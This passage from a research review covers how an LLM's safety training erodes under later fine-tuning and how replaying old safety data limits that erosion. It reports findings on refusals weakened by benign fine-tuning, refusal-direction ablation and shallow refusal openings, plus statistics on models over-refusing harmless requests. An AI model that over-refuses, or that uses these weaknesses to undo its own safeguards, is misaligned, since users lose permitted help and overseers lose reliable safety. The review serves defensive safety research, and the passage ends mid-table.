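Forgetting might happen because the new objective pushes the weights in the opposite direction from the old one. To test this, Bhandari and colleagues computed two gradients (the direction in which each objective would move the weights) at intervals during the second stage, one from the current training batch and one from a fixed batch of the older pairs. They compared the two using cosine similarity, which is −1 for opposite directions, 0 for directions at right angles and +1 for identical ones.

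All eight runs gave values close to zero, from −0.007 to +0.028. The weights also moved almost at right angles to the first-stage adapter (the set of added LoRA weights), by 4.5% to 16.1% of its size. Bhandari and colleagues concluded that direct opposition was probably not the main cause, and suggested gradual drift, unequal signal strength or the loss of exposure to the old data instead. They called this evidence suggestive because it covers only the LoRA weights and one reference batch.

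In the UltraFeedback run that trained on honesty first, the gradient cosine was −0.001, even though the honesty margin more than doubled during instruction-following training, from 5.3 to 13.1. If the cosine can't detect support this strong between objectives, it probably can't rule out opposition either. Gradients from small batches are noisy, and noise pulls the cosine towards zero whatever the true relationship.

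The adapter comparison has its own problem. LoRA normally gives half of its added matrices random starting values, and these probably account for most of the adapters' size after the first stage. That size was almost the same on every dataset (between 48.8 and 49.4), although the number of training steps ranged from about 58 to 875. An update at right angles to mostly random values could still reverse part of what the first stage taught.

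### What fixed responses cannot show

The evaluation only scored responses that someone else had written. Bhandari and colleagues chose this partly to avoid generating harmful text, and it makes the measurements repeatable, but the model might never write either response in a pair. For example, one reply might state the dose limit for a painkiller while the other names a larger dose. If the margin between them halves, the model may still keep to the limit in its own words, or it may have begun to recommend a double dose in wording that no pair contains. The experiment therefore gives no attack success rate or over-refusal rate.

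Meta had already trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to be safe before Bhandari and colleagues began, so a model with 50% accuracy is already fairly careful. After helpfulness training, harmlessness accuracy was still 61.4%. The model had lost part of a preference added on top of Meta's safety training, which does not show that a trained-out behaviour came back.

Finally, every run dropped all the older pairs. No run kept them for comparison, so some of the erosion might have happened anyway. The older pairs were old only in that the model was trained on them first. Each result also comes from a single random seed.

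### Early protection against forgetting: CPPO

Researchers who develop methods to reduce forgetting usually compare them with a model trained without such protection, and often with one that also trains on all the old data. Those comparisons are useful here regardless of the methods' merits.

An early example is *CPPO* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2024), which modifies PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. The method adds a penalty for changing the probabilities that the previous policy gave to its responses, then adjusts the strength of both the learning and the penalty for each sampled response. Both are stronger for responses that are probable and highly rewarded. For responses that are probable but poorly rewarded, or improbable but highly rewarded, the learning is stronger and the penalty weaker, because the old probability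 needs to change. Both are weaker for responses that are improbable and poorly rewarded, which the method treats as noise.

The experiment used summaries of Reddit posts. The first task covered posts from a relationships forum, and the second covered posts on 28 other subjects, such as books and cooking. The policy was the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. A larger reward model, trained on people's preferences from both tasks, scored the summaries.

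Reinforcement learning on the first task raised the first-task score from about 1.50 to 2.63. Ordinary PPO on the second task, with no old data and no protection against forgetting, lowered that score by 0.144, or about 13% of the gain. When Zhang and colleagues retrained on the data from both tasks, the score fell by 0.061. With CPPO, which used no old data, it rose by about 0.16 during the second task.

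Keeping the old feedback reduced the loss by more than half, from 0.144 to 0.061. This result bears most directly on dropping feedback, but both tasks reward good summaries, and neither involves a behaviour anyone would want to suppress.

### COPR and the value of a small store

A partly overlapping team later used more varied tasks and larger models. In *COPR*, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-7B on three tasks in turn: answering questions from HH-RLHF, summarising Reddit posts, and continuing film reviews in a positive tone.

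COPR starts from the formula for the optimal policy but applies it only to the few responses that people ranked for a given prompt:

P*(y) = π_old(y) · e^(A(y)/β) / (sum of the same expression over the ranked responses)

A(y) is a bounded score that depends on the response's rank. Suppose two responses start out equally likely, their scores are +0.5 and −0.5, and β is 0.5. The target probability for the preferred response is then 88%. Training moves the policy towards that target and stops there, whereas DPO would keep widening the gap between the two responses each time it replayed the pair.

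COPR stores 5% of the examples from old tasks and their targets. It penalises the policy for departing from those targets by more than a set threshold, and the penalty grows for as long as the departure continues.

Zhang and colleagues measured forgetting as the average drop from a task's best earlier score, on a scale from 0 to 1. Forgetting was 0.056 without the constraint on old preferences. Plain replay of the stored examples reduced it to 0.025 and the full COPR method reduced it to 0.019, so replay alone achieved about five sixths of the reduction. Full retraining on all the old and new data gave higher final scores than COPR on all three tasks, by about 0.01 or less.

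An earlier version of the paper, *COPR* (2024), varied how much old data it stored. Forgetting was 0.041 with 1% of the old data, and 0.022, 0.029 and 0.019 with 2%, 5% and 10%, so the gains beyond 2% are hard to tell from noise. Task order mattered about as much, since one ordering raised forgetting to 0.049 even with 5% stored.

These results are encouraging for a developer who can't keep all the old feedback, but only for behaviours that a small random sample covers. The question-answering task had about 35,200 training examples, so a 5% store holds about 1,760 of them. If one example in 10,000 concerned a particular hazard, the full set would contain three or four such examples, and the store would most likely contain none. To be sure of keeping them, a developer would have to select them deliberately.

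### LifeAlign and a store that expires by age

*LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six tasks, including two on harmlessness and one on factual accuracy. Its main runs used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba.

The method changes both the loss and how it updates the weights. It multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by (1 − σ(r))², where r is the pair's margin. The multiplier is 0.25 at a margin of 0 and about 0.014 at a margin of 2, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect on training. If the model starts to get a pair wrong, that pair's multiplier rises again.

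After each task, the method adjusts the change in the weights before adding it permanently. It discards the weakest components, which it treats as noise, and keeps those that account for at least 90% of the change's squared size. It then splits the rest into a part that lies along the directions of earlier updates and a part at right angles to them. It adds the right-angle part unchanged but halves the part along earlier directions, because changes in those directions are most likely to overwrite what the model learned earlier.

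Li and colleagues scored each task with two measures of overlap with reference answers and one rating from an AI judge, then averaged the three on a scale of 0 to 100. Scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 13.4 points with plain sequential training and 4.5 points with ordinary replay. With LifeAlign, they rose by 0.9 points, and the final average score was 37.7, close to the 38.0 the model reached when trained on all six tasks together.

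Most of the improvement came from processing the weight changes. The AI judge's ratings on earlier tasks fell 7.0 points with neither component, 4.5 with the new loss alone, and almost not at all with the weight processing alone. The results also varied between models, with scores on earlier tasks rising 2.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and falling 1.7 for Mistral-7B.

LifeAlign also removes old feedback. It adds a random 20% of each task's data to a fixed-size store and removes the oldest examples when the store is full. The method kept average scores high over six tasks with this rule, but Li and colleagues did not compare it with a rule that removes examples at random or protects certain subjects, so the results don't show that expiry by age is safe.

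These gains don't carry over to every experiment. CPPO improved old tasks in its own experiment, but in the six-task test it lost 8.4 points, nearly twice as much as ordinary replay. In the COPR experiment it also forgot more than DPO with replay (0.031 against 0.024). Zhang and colleagues found that CPPO did best in a separate test with tasks from different Reddit subjects. It seems to do well only when the tasks resemble each other.

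Low forgetting can also mean that a model has learned little. In the six-task test, L2P, a method that trains short prompts instead of the model's weights, had the best average result for forgetting, a gain of 1.9 points, but the lowest final score, 18.8.

Among these remedies, plain replay has the most consistent record, since it reduced forgetting in both the 2025 and 2026 studies. None of the three papers reports how often its final model complied with harmful requests, so a model could have a good average score despite a serious fault on a rare subject.

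### Reward models trained on the latest round

In reinforcement learning, old feedback reaches the policy through a reward model. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested what happens over four rounds of training when each new reward model learns only from the latest feedback.

They used a fixed "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters as a simulated labeller and treated its scores as the true reward, so that they could measure that reward exactly. In each round, the current policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. A much smaller reward model, with 70 million parameters in most runs, learned from those choices. A policy with 410 million parameters then trained against the small reward model for 6,000 steps. Most settings ran with eight random seeds.

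The concern was overoptimisation, in which a policy's score from the small reward model rises while its gold score stalls or falls. Overoptimisation was severe in the first round, when the policy's average gold score dropped below zero at a KL divergence of about 200 from its starting point.

Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of building the training set for each new reward model. One used only the latest round's preference pairs, one combined the pairs from every round, and one sampled from all rounds but kept the total to the size of a single round. To isolate the effect of the data, they restarted the policy from the same supervised model each time and used only the newest reward model.

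Combining all the pairs gave the highest gold scores, most clearly at moderate KL from the starting policy. The mixture came second, slightly ahead of the latest pairs alone. The same ranking appeared as early as the second round. All three options were much better than stopping after one round, and the gold score did not collapse at high KL with any of them.

By the fourth round, the joined set was four times as large as the mixture or the latest pairs alone, so its advantage may come mostly from having more data. The mixture tests the value of old pairs more fairly because it replaces some new pairs with old ones and keeps the total fixed. It did only slightly better than the latest pairs alone. In this experiment, old feedback helped mainly by adding to the total, and a developer who replaced it with the same amount of new feedback would have lost little.

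However, the design favours the latest-only option in one respect. In the algorithm Wolf and colleagues describe, every round collects preferences on the same instructions, so dropping earlier rounds removes only comparisons between responses that earlier policies wrote, and no subject is lost. In another respect the design favours keeping old data, because the gold model's preferences never change, so there are no outdated labels of the kind that methods like Non-Stationary DPO are meant to discount. The gold score is also an average over general instructions, so a failure on one rare subject would barely change it.

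A developer who has deleted the old pairs may still have the old reward models. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the scores of all the earlier reward models, averaging their weights, and taking the lowest score. With the 70-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or the weights did not clearly beat using the newest reward model alone. With the 160-million-parameter models, by the fourth round, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both came close to the results from combining all the data. Old reward models might partly replace deleted feedback if they are good enough, although even the larger ones here were tiny by present standards.

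### Restarting the policy or continuing it

Wolf and colleagues also compared restarting the policy from the supervised model each round with continuing from the previous round's policy. Restarting was more reliable. In the runs that continued, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. The runs that restarted used the same mixture of preference data and improved every round.

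The researchers attribute part of the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's responses. After prolonged training, the policy concentrated its probability on fewer responses, so later rounds had fewer alternatives to reward. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its result produced steady improvement, but did not recover the runs that had gone most wrong.

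This complicates the case for continued training as a safeguard, because starting from the previous release also keeps any bad behaviour the policy learned by exploiting an earlier reward model. Restarting removes that behaviour, but Wolf and colleagues found restarting safer in a setting where the data still covered every instruction. If the only pairs on painkillers had been in an expired batch, restarting would also have removed what the policy had learned from them.

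### Forgetting in the policy and blind spots in the reward model

Suppose a model begins to suggest larger painkiller doses after an update. The reward model may still score the cautious reply higher, and training on other subjects may have changed the policy's answer. This kind of forgetting in the policy should be fairly easy to repair, because more training on dose questions against the same reward model would push the policy back toward the cautious reply.

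The other possibility is that the developer trained a new reward model without the old pairs, and it now scores both replies about equally or favours the larger dose. More training against that reward model won't restore the caution and may remove what is left of it. A KL penalty or a better starting point would only slow the change. The developer has to correct the reward model by finding the old pairs or collecting new ones on the same subject.

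The CPPO experiment gives a rough idea of how much each problem can contribute. After training on the first task, the reward model agreed with people's choices on that task 74.4% of the time. Zhang and colleagues then trained it further on the second task's feedback alone, and its agreement on the first task fell to 69.7%. With a method that limits changes to the weights that mattered most for the first task, agreement fell only to 72.0%. This protection barely affected agreement on the second task, which was about 75% either way.

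They then ran ordinary PPO against each of these reward models. The policy's first-task score fell by the 0.144 given earlier with the unprotected reward model, and by 0.080 with the protected one. The policy had no protection in either run, so over 40% of its apparent forgetting came from the reward model, even though the two reward models differed in accuracy by just over two percentage points.

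This reward model had at least been trained on the old feedback once. Wolf and colleagues trained each new reward model from the same starting checkpoint, as a developer might do after deleting an old batch. A model trained that way learns about the old subject only by generalising from the new pairs. On safety, it may generalise in the wrong direction, as Bai and colleagues' reward models trained on helpfulness did.

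DPO does not use a separate reward model, so if an update continues from the previous release, any loss of previously learned behaviour is due to forgetting in the policy.

A developer who uses a reward model can tell the two problems apart by scoring the old pairs with the new reward model, which doesn't require training on them. Pairs dropped from training could therefore still serve as a test, if the developer is allowed to keep them. The test needs enough pairs on the subject in question. With 300 pairs, an accuracy near 72% has a margin of error of about five points either way, which is too large to reliably detect a fall like the one from 74.4% to 69.7%.

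## Experiments on later fine-tuning with and without replayed safety examples

Many updates teach a model a skill unrelated to safety, such as summarising reports or writing code in a company's style. Researchers simulate these updates with supervised fine-tuning on an ordinary task, with or without some safety examples mixed in. A safety example is usually a harmful request paired with a refusal, so it resembles a correction more than a preference pair. The fine-tuned models then write their own replies, so researchers can measure attack success and over-refusal rates, which are missing from the studies of preference pairs.

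### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the replies for harm on a scale from 1 to 5. The share of replies with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. A second everyday dataset had a similar effect.

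Mixing safety examples into the Alpaca data helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 21.8% with 250 safety examples, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000, far above the original 5.5%. Qi and colleagues expected this, because the original model had learned its caution through RLHF, while the added examples only trained it to imitate written refusals. The safety examples also came from a public dataset, so the experiment didn't test the effect of OpenAI's own safety data.

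### An experiment that separates two kinds of replay

Replayed safety examples can protect a model by training it on good answers again or by keeping its behaviour close to what it was before the update. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) switched each of these effects on and off separately in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*.

The experiments used two small open chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each was fine-tuned on three tasks in turn: generating code, summarising German texts and answering science questions, with 5,000 examples per task. Each stage trained a LoRA adapter and merged it into the model, and the next stage continued from the merged weights. The main comparison without replay covered all six possible task orders.

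For replay, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed the same 500 safety examples into every task, so that they made up one in eleven training examples. Of these, 350 were harmful requests paired with refusals, and 150 were harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers. They drew the examples from WildJailbreak, a public safety dataset, using only prompts that the original model already handled correctly.

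The training loss has three terms:

loss = CE(task answers) + β · CE(stored answers) + α · MSE(model's logits, original model's logits)

CE is cross-entropy, which falls as the model gives the target text a higher probability. Logits are the raw scores a model gives every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. MSE is the mean squared difference between the two models' logits across the text of each stored answer.

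When α and β are both zero, the model trains only on the task. Setting β to 1 adds training on the stored answers, and setting α to 1 adds a penalty for departing from the original model's scores. The fourth arm uses both. The replay arms took about 10% more training steps than the task-only arm, so the researchers ran a control with the same steps and batches but no loss on the buffer. On average, its attack success differed from the task-only arm's by at most 3.3 percentage points, too little to explain the main results.

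The attack success rate covers 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The main over-refusal rate covers 500 requests from OR-Bench-hard, a collection of harmless prompts chosen because they look dangerous. Classifier models judged all the replies, and nobody checked those judgments for errors by hand.

### What the updates did without replay

Averaged over the six orders, attack success rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. Both models ended above their original level in every order. Llama's increase is the clearer sign that a trained-out behaviour returned, because the original Llama rarely complied with harmful requests, while the original Mistral complied with more than half.

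Final attack success depended on the order of the tasks, ranging from 57.9% to 76.2% on Mistral and from 19.6% to 52.1% on Llama. It was highest when science questions came last. But when science questions were Llama's first update, they raised attack success only to 10.4%, compared with about 30% for either of the other tasks. A developer who tested each update separately on the original model would have judged the science questions the safest of the three.

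Attack success sometimes fell between updates. On Mistral, a final round of code training lowered it from 72.9% to 57.9% in one task order. Attack success also rose when the model was trained on only one type of task. Three successive batches of code, totalling 5,000 examples, raised it by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama.

*SafeAnchor* (2026) found a steadier decline in Llama-2-7B-Chat as it was adapted to three subject areas in turn. Its safety score fell from 91.4 to 78.3, then 61.5, then 43.6, with each update doing slightly more damage than the one before. A developer who accepts a small loss at each release could therefore end up with a large total loss.

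Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that look dangerous, also changed, and on Llama it changed more than attack success. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared all four arms in three of the orders. In those orders, training on the tasks alone raised Llama's attack success from 5.8% to 38.3% but cut its over-refusal from 72.4% to 11.1%. The updates would have improved the model if both kinds of error counted equally, though few developers would count them that way. The result suggests that the model became less inclined to refuse in general.

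### What replay changed

The table gives the average results at the end of the same three orders. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: attack success | Llama: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no update | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| Tasks only | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Tasks and stored answers | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
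| Tasks and score matching | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Tasks, stored answers and score matching | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

Training on the stored answers almost eliminated compliance with harmful requests, but it made Mistral refuse two thirds of the harmless ones. Llama's over-refusal on this test was already too high to rise much. On XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that the original Llama mostly answered, Llama's over-refusal rose from 4.8% to 24.9% with stored answers. It was 4.5% with score matching and 10.5% with both methods.

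The effects of the two methods also partly overlap. On Mistral, stored answers lowered attack success by 68.6 points when added to task training alone, but by only 39.6 points when score matching was already in use. However, the model trained with both methods refused somewhat fewer harmless requests than the one trained with stored answers alone.

The combined method averaged 7.4% attack success on Mistral and 1.1% on Llama across all six task orders. Replay also removed most of the effect of task order, with Mistral's results ranging from 6.2% to 8.8%. The advantage over the original model did not extend to another set of harmful requests, where Llama complied 4.7% of the time with the combined method, against 4.1% for the original.

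The task results did not reveal any of these differences. Mistral's average code score was between 53.2 and 54.1 in all four arms, although over-refusal ranged from 4% to 66%. A developer who checked only whether the model had learned the task would have found the four models nearly identical.

Repeating one order with three random seeds gave the same pattern. A smaller check on Google's Gemma-2-9B did too. Task training alone raised that model's attack success from 2.1% to an average of 8.5%, while the combined method kept it at 2.1%.

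### Why matching an old model keeps its faults

The updates raised the original Mistral's compliance with the harmful requests from 52.1% to 69.6%, and that rise is the safety it lost. The 1.0% figure for stored answers is mostly the result of new safety training, so comparing it with 69.6% would greatly exaggerate how much safety the model forgot.

Score matching comes closer than cross-entropy to testing retention, because its penalty is zero when the updated model gives the same scores as the original. Suppose the original model stays within the maximum painkiller dose 80% of the time and names a larger dose the other 20%. Score matching pulls the updated model back towards 80% from either side, while cross-entropy on a stored cautious answer keeps pushing it towards 100%.

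This happens even when the buffer contains no bad behaviour. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado had removed the harmful requests that the original model answered, so the matching term never directly rewarded compliance. But it also didn't train the model to be more cautious than before, and most of the original model's faults remained on requests outside the buffer. On Llama, the matching term preserved the opposite fault, with over-refusal at 74.9%.

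Like a KL penalty computed on stored old prompts, score matching needs no human labels, only prompts and some text on which to compare scores. The drawback is that it also trains the model to match the previous release's flaws, including mistakes that newer feedback was meant to correct.

### What happened to the refusal direction

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also checked whether the updated models still refused through the same internal mechanism. Arditi and colleagues had found that refusal in many chat models depends largely on a single direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Subtracting the average activations over a set of harmless prompts from the average over a set of harmful ones gives this direction. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used 112 prompts of each kind and one fixed layer in each model.

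They compared each updated model's direction with the original's using cosine similarity, where 1 means no change. On Mistral, the cosine was 0.74 after task training alone and 0.72 after training with stored answers. The direction had turned a little over 40 degrees in both models, but the first complied with 69.6% of harmful requests and the second with 1.0%. Score matching kept the cosine at 0.98 but had an attack success rate of 46.7%, while the combined method kept it at 0.96 and had a rate of 7.1%, so a developer can't tell from the angle alone whether an update has damaged safety.

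They then removed the direction from the activations and counted how many refusals disappeared on 60 other harmful prompts. In the original Llama, 69% of refusals disappeared, compared with 71% after score matching and 6% after training on stored answers. For Mistral, the figures were 42% in the original, 32% after score matching and 19% after training on stored answers.

Replaying refusals may therefore do more to teach a model a partly new way of refusing than to preserve the old one. The evidence for this is limited, because a different layer or direction might still account for the refusals that remained.

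*RefusalGuard* (2026) supports preserving a model's internal structure. Its method protects the activations involved in refusal, and models fine-tuned with it on school maths problems stayed much safer than models fine-tuned with ordinary LoRA. The two findings are compatible because a model can become safe after its refusal direction has moved, even if keeping the internals fixed can help a well-behaved model stay that way.

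### Replaying the data that taught the refusals

The 2026 experiment did not test what happens when a developer keeps or drops the data that originally taught a model caution, because Mistral and Llama had not learned theirs from WildJailbreak. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this by doing the safety training themselves. They trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 WildJailbreak examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests with answers. They then fine-tuned it on maths problems, film-review sentiment or code, with or without a small sample of the original safety data.

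Without any protection, attacks succeeded 66.0% of the time after an update on maths, 46.4% after one on code and 6.2% after one on film reviews, so the subject of an update can matter as much as the lack of safety data. Replay with score matching kept attack success at 0.5%, 0.5% and 0.7%, but lowered scores on the new tasks by one to three percentage points. Score matching probably did so much better here than on Mistral because the model whose scores it matched had just learned to refuse.

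Alssum and colleagues also tried methods that need no stored safety examples during the update. One, learning without forgetting, penalises changes in the model's last hidden states, the activations just before its output, and measures them only on the new task's data. With this method, the attack success rate was between 2.1% and 4.3%. The protection carried over quite well in these tests, at least to broad kinds of harm, although a penalty measured only on new prompts doesn't guarantee this in principle.

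Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for safety, was much less dependable. Attack success was 1.6% after fine-tuning on film reviews but 44.8% after fine-tuning on maths. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado likewise got mixed results from SafeLoRA, which adjusts the weight changes after training without replaying examples. On Llama, it lowered attack success from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised over-refusal from 11.1% to 43.7%. At the same setting, it did not help Mistral.

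Outside researchers can rarely get the original safety data for a released model, but the developers of OLMo 2, an open model, published its training data. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version on five ordinary tasks, with and without replaying the original safety data, which made up 10% of the mix when included. The average rate of harmful replies was 0.95% without replay and 0.60% with it.

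Dropping the original data therefore worsened OLMo 2's result by about a third of a percentage point, much less than in Unforgotten Safety. This may be because a model learns to refuse more firmly from full instruction training than from a single round of 10,000 examples. The OLMo 2 version had received only supervised training, so this experiment did not replay or drop human preference feedback either.

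Public safety datasets were a risky substitute. When Fang and colleagues replaced OLMo 2's own data with BeaverTails, a widely used public set, the harmful rate rose to 14.0%. BeaverTails also raised Llama-3-8B's rate from 6.3% to 31.6%. Another public set, Aegis, improved Llama but made OLMo 2 slightly worse. Fang and colleagues blamed unchecked, low-quality examples. *DataRx* (2026) also found that the results of mixing in random safety examples vary widely between safety datasets.

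Their own method has the model write safety-related requests and answer them, then replays the results. On Llama, replaying the raw output lowered the rate of harmful replies only from 6.3% to 5.9%. Removing the unsafe answers lowered it to 5.0%, and rewriting them as refusals, while making sure they were well represented in the sample, lowered it to 0.6%. As with score matching, copying the old model's behaviour mostly preserved it, and the improvement came from correcting the unsafe answers.

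Fang and colleagues measured harmful replies and task accuracy but not over-refusal, so some of that improvement may have come from the models refusing more requests in general. They also found that more replay wasn't always better. On one test, Llama's rate of harmful replies after maths training was 0.9% when synthetic safety data made up 10% of the mix and 8.1% when it made up 30%.

### How many safety examples an update needs

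A few hundred replayed safety examples usually provide most of the benefit. Alssum and colleagues normally stored one safety example for every 20 new ones, which meant 250 for the maths task. Attack success was 2.3% with 250 examples, 2.4% with 150 and 3.5% with 50. These figures come from a harder test in which a tenth of the new data was harmful, so an ordinary update may need fewer.

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, varied the number of safety examples more widely. They trained Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples and added between 50 and 1,000 examples from a public safety set. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on the SALAD-Bench test. With no safety examples, the rate was about 58%.

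| Safety examples added | Random choice | Refusals spread across types of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

To decide which examples to use, Pham and colleagues sorted the safety data by behaviour into four groups: refusals of harmful requests, safe answers to harmful requests, needless refusals of harmless requests, and ordinary helpful answers. Fifty refusals of harmful requests protected the model better than fifty examples of any other kind. The team then picked refusals evenly from each category of harm, which gave the figures in the right-hand column.

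Careful selection helped most when there were few examples, but quantity mattered more. With 150 examples, selection lowered attack success from 27.4% to 20.4%, whereas adding another 100 at random lowered it to 14.4%. The paper's headline result, a 41% reduction in a harmfulness score, used 100 selected examples, which is 0.5% of the training data, although the abstract gives 0.05%.

These figures are the best available hint of what happens as a store of old feedback shrinks. Cutting a store of randomly chosen examples from 1,000 to 500 would raise attack success by less than two points, but cutting it from 250 to 100 would add 24 points. A developer could discard old safety examples for some time with little visible effect, then suddenly lose much of the protection.

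However, the comparison has an important weakness because its main model appears to have been the pretrained Llama 2 rather than the chat version. The experiment therefore mostly measured how many examples it takes to teach refusal alongside ordinary data, which resembles retraining from the base more than continued training. Pham and colleagues found that more examples and careful selection also helped models that had already been through chat training, including Llama-3-Instruct, but they tested those models with only 50 and 100 examples.

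### What the buffer does to harmless requests

Pham and colleagues found that as they added more safety examples, over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) rose noticeably while the gains in safety levelled off. In the harder runs by Alssum and colleagues, over-refusal was about 1% without protection, 9% to 16% with replay and score matching, and 1% to 3% with the method that used no stored safety examples.

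Replaying a larger share of harmless prompts can reduce over-refusal. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated the combined method on Mistral in two task orders, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts in the buffer instead of 350 harmful and 150 harmless. Over-refusal fell from 58.8% to 48.0% in the first order and from 64.6% to 50.0% in the second, while attack success rose from 8.3% to 13.8% and from 6.7% to 7.9%. Even with the more balanced buffer, Mistral refused almost four times as many harmless requests as it had originally.

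The harmless examples seem to work best when they closely resemble the harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) identified features of harmful requests that models learn to associate with refusal, then built harmless requests with the same features. Using 248 of these gave a better balance between safety and helpfulness than using about 22,000 general Alpaca examples. For the painkiller case, that would mean storing ordinary questions about dose limits alongside the dangerous ones. Unrelated examples, such as recipes and travel tips, would probably do little.

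The wording of the stored answers also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared safety answers that only refuse, answers that only explain what is wrong with the request, and answers that do both. Explanations alone caused the fewest false refusals with anywhere from 256 to 2,048 safety examples.

In a more extreme case, *Safety for Whom* (2026) used training without replay to teach Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, to refuse harmful political requests. Unsafe replies in other areas fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, but refusals of safe requests on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%.

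An age limit on feedback could unintentionally change the balance of safety examples. In Anthropic's 2022 data, it would have removed nearly all the red-teaming comparisons. In another dataset, the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones might be older, perhaps because the developer fixed over-refusal once and then stopped collecting them. The age limit would then leave mostly refusals, and the updated model might score better on safety tests while refusing ordinary questions about medicine.

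### Larger models and repeated releases

There is little evidence from larger models, and it concerns updates without replay. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, compared two medical models with the general Qwen3 models from which they were fine-tuned. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 at 8 billion parameters and from 6.40 to 4.85 at 32 billion. The larger model lost more, and after medical training it scored lower than the smaller model had before it. Two pairs can't establish a trend, but they give no reason to assume that size alone protects a model.

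Medical fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared several medical models with their base versions and found that one family, UltraMedical, had become consistently safer, while three others, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, had become less safe. Comparisons of released models can't isolate the cause, because the developers used different data and methods.

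The replay experiments used open models with at most 9 billion parameters, and the main ones trained adapters instead of all the weights. Adapter training is probably not the whole cause of the damage, since Qi and colleagues saw refusals weaken in Llama-2 when they updated every weight. A commercial update usually covers many subjects, whereas these models were trained on thousands of examples of a single narrow task. The damage may therefore be larger than a developer would normally see.

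The experiments also never stopped replay partway through a series of updates. The safety examples were either present throughout an update or missing from it, and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado replayed the same 500 in all three updates. With a twelve-month expiry rule, a model might train on a set of refusals through several releases and then go without them. The repeated training might make the refusal behaviour last, or attack success might rise as quickly as it did in models that never had replay.

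## Studies of whether a trained-out behaviour is erased or only suppressed

Once feedback against a behaviour stops, how long the behaviour stays away depends partly on what that feedback did to the model. Suppose the 3,000 painkiller pairs cut the rate at which a model names a larger dose from 20% to 0.5%. Training may have erased the behaviour, so the model would have to relearn it from examples. Or training may have only suppressed it, through a small change that makes the behaviour unlikely but leaves the model as able to produce it as before. An update on unrelated subjects could then disturb that change and bring back the larger doses, even if nobody added examples of them.

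The question of whether a trained-out behaviour is erased or only suppressed arises when a developer continues training the same model. A developer who retrains from the base model starts with the old behaviour not yet suppressed. The same question applies to the caution a model learned from old feedback. An update that makes the model careless may have destroyed that caution, or may have left most of it in place but unused, in which case a few new examples could restore it. Researchers have offered three main explanations for why safety training is so easily undone, and these overlap more than they conflict.

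### Safety in the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared chat models with the pretrained models they came from. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Forcing the pretrained Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, to begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its rate of harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1%. The pretrained model had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training can achieve most of its effect just by making such openings likely.

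They also measured how far the chat model's predictions differed from the pretrained model's at each token (a word or piece of a word) in a set of harmful answers. The difference was large over the first few tokens and small after that. The chat model rarely began a harmful answer, but once given the beginning of one, it predicted the rest much as the pretrained model did.

Ordinary feedback tends to produce this pattern. Once a policy reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful answer for the reward model to penalise, so the tokens after the opening get little training. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions about the pretrained model, gradient descent has this effect in both supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

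If this account is right, how the answers in an update begin matters more than their subject. For example, training a model to begin summaries without preamble could make direct openings more likely in all its replies, including those to harmful requests. Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two chat models on ordinary tasks, with and without a limit on how much the first five tokens could change. Before fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Llama and 1.8% against Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT. The table gives the percentages afterwards.

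| New task | Llama: ordinary training | Llama: opening protected | Gemma: ordinary training | Gemma: opening protected |
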